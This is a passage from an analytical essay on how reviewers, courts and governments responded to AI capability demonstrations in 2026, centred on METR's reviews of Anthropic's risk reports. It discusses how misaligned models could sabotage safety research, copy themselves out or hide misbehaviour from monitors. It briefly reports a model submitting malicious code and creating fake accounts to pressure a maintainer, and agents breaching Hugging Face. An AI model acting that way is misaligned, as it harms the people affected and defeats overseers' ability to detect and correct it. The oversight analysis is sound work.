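As reported, neither text names a particular demonstration. The remark about escaping constraints could refer to the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents or to other incidents. China had also been writing AI rules for years, so faster legislation may result more from existing plans than from anything an American company showed in 2026.

### METR: low risk, for a reason that may not last

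METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, relies on developers to share information voluntarily, whereas governments can threaten those that refuse. In October it reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that dealt with misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems might, for example, sabotage safety research or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", one step worse than its "very low" rating in February, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia.

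Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

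The payoff model shows why the reason for a low rating matters. Its formula for stringency is (1 − s)m/10, where m is capability and s is the share of harm that safeguards remove. Stringency is 0.2 both for a weak model with no working safeguards (m = 2, s = 0) and for a strong one whose safeguards remove three quarters of the harm (m = 8, s = 0.75). If capability then rises by 2 points, stringency doubles to 0.4 for the weak model but rises only to 0.25 for the strong one. METR's conclusion puts Anthropic nearer to the first case for this danger, where trust rests on the model's weakness and shrinks with each successful demonstration of capability.

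A clean record also becomes less informative as models become more capable. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's argument, says the argument's most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight on purpose. Many of the other claims depend on this one because they treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that little misbehaviour occurs.

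Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that monitoring would catch nine in ten such models and never raise a false alarm. If monitoring finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 1 per cent. If more capable misaligned models could hide well enough that monitoring would catch only two in ten, finding nothing should lower her estimate only to about 8 per cent.

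In a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the incident's transcripts when it published the risk report.

METR had given a similarly divided opinion in May on whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the company's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by its own tests and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

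By November METR was less reassured about research automation. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a reviewer's approval may be out of date within months if limited capability is the main reason for trusting the developer.

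### How independent a reviewer can be

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, although the review was critical, and that counts in Anthropic's favour. But when a developer has a veto and no review appears, outsiders can't tell whether nobody wrote one or the developer suppressed it. Similarly, investors in Dye's model can't tell whether a manager who discloses nothing has any news.

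METR had wider access in November and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That risk is real when developers are racing, but a company could use the same argument to hide almost anything about its progress. Because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR's account of what it saw.

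In September Amodei had promised to embed outside evaluators such as METR in Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejected the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. It also cited METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is stronger. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic suggests that those ties have not silenced it, but METR can't stop a release by criticising it.

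### The lawsuit that quotes the developers

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The injunction would not restrict existing models.

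The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers, and that the plaintiffs have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the harm. The complaint cites the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. It also quotes company leaders, including Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, who said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* adds that in 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four.

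The plaintiffs use such warnings to argue that the companies knew their products were dangerous and had no realistic plan to control them, though a developer might hope the warnings will make it look honest. In the payoff model, a warning used this way counts as an admission that m is high and s is low.

If suits like this succeed, developers will have a reason to warn less. The warnings that remain might be more believable, because a company that only wanted publicity would be less willing to risk a court order. But companies that sell shares to the public cannot stop warning entirely, because they have to tell investors about serious risks. The complaint also cites Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator two days earlier, in which the company said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Staying silent would also do little to protect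 a single company if the court froze all five.

Meta declined to comment and the other defendants did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In an earlier case, Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over harm to children, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". In October eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states also want a court to bar the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

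These suits are poor evidence of how courts respond to capability demonstrations, because a complaint shows only what the plaintiffs want. The November suit also followed months of reports about AI agents hacking companies and government websites, as well as midterm elections in which Democrats won back Congress, so no single demonstration can explain it.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement saying that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

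The signers accept that Anthropic is competent but complain that it is not careful enough, and a capability demonstration does little to prove care. METR's finding two weeks earlier that the company's development had sped up lends some support to the charge that it is racing.

The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. If a company can withdraw such a pledge before it has to pause, the pledge constrains it much less than it appeared to, so officials have reason to give less weight to the next one.

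Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, before the statement appeared. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms included Anthropic's enormous computing deals and its weaker pause policy. Amodei admitted some mistakes but said a careful company has more influence on the industry if it is also at the frontier. He defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

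Amodei also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made. He wrote that it had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and that it probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Its filters against biological weapons are strict enough that competitors advertise their own looser ones. Both sacrifices are stronger evidence of care than a statement of principles. But the White House blocked wider access to Mythos Preview from 30 April, so Anthropic did not choose all of the delay. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

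### Why the responses differed

The governments with the closest dealings with Anthropic over Mythos Preview differed in more than how worried they were:

| | Power over Anthropic in spring 2026 | Technical staff | Access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Testing by agreement | An institute with comparable tests since 2023 | Early, by invitation |
| European Union | Fines and recalls, but only from 2 August | Still needed its own hacking testers, according to CEPS | Offered around 1 June, not in place on 1 July |
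| United States | Export controls and government contracts | Intelligence agencies and a small testing centre | In use at the NSA by early May |

Britain was among the first to test the model despite having the least legal power, so legal power does not explain who got access. Technical staff may explain it better. Expert testers can vouch for a developer's claims, and giving access to a tester that cannot fine the developer is fairly low-risk. But Britain is also a close American ally, and Washington's approval seems to have mattered for the EU. There are too few governments to tell how much each factor mattered.

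The developer's own choices also mattered. OpenAI offered the Commission access in May, when it faced the same EU laws and staff as Anthropic. Its model may have been less sensitive, or OpenAI may have seen an easy way to look more cooperative than its rival.

Differences in legal power help explain whom each overseer acted on. Britain's financial authorities instructed banks, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic directly, and the nonprofits turned to a state law on business practices because Congress had passed no law that would do what they wanted. Counting only restrictions on developers would therefore miss much of the response to Mythos Preview.

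The EU's dependence on American companies weakens its legal powers in a way that is not apparent from the text of the AI Act. European utilities and agencies wanted Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own systems, so a recall would hurt the people the Commission was trying to protect. The US government could also overrule any promise of access from Anthropic. A fine would avoid the harm of a recall, but Anthropic still could not lawfully hand over a model that Washington had forbidden it to share.
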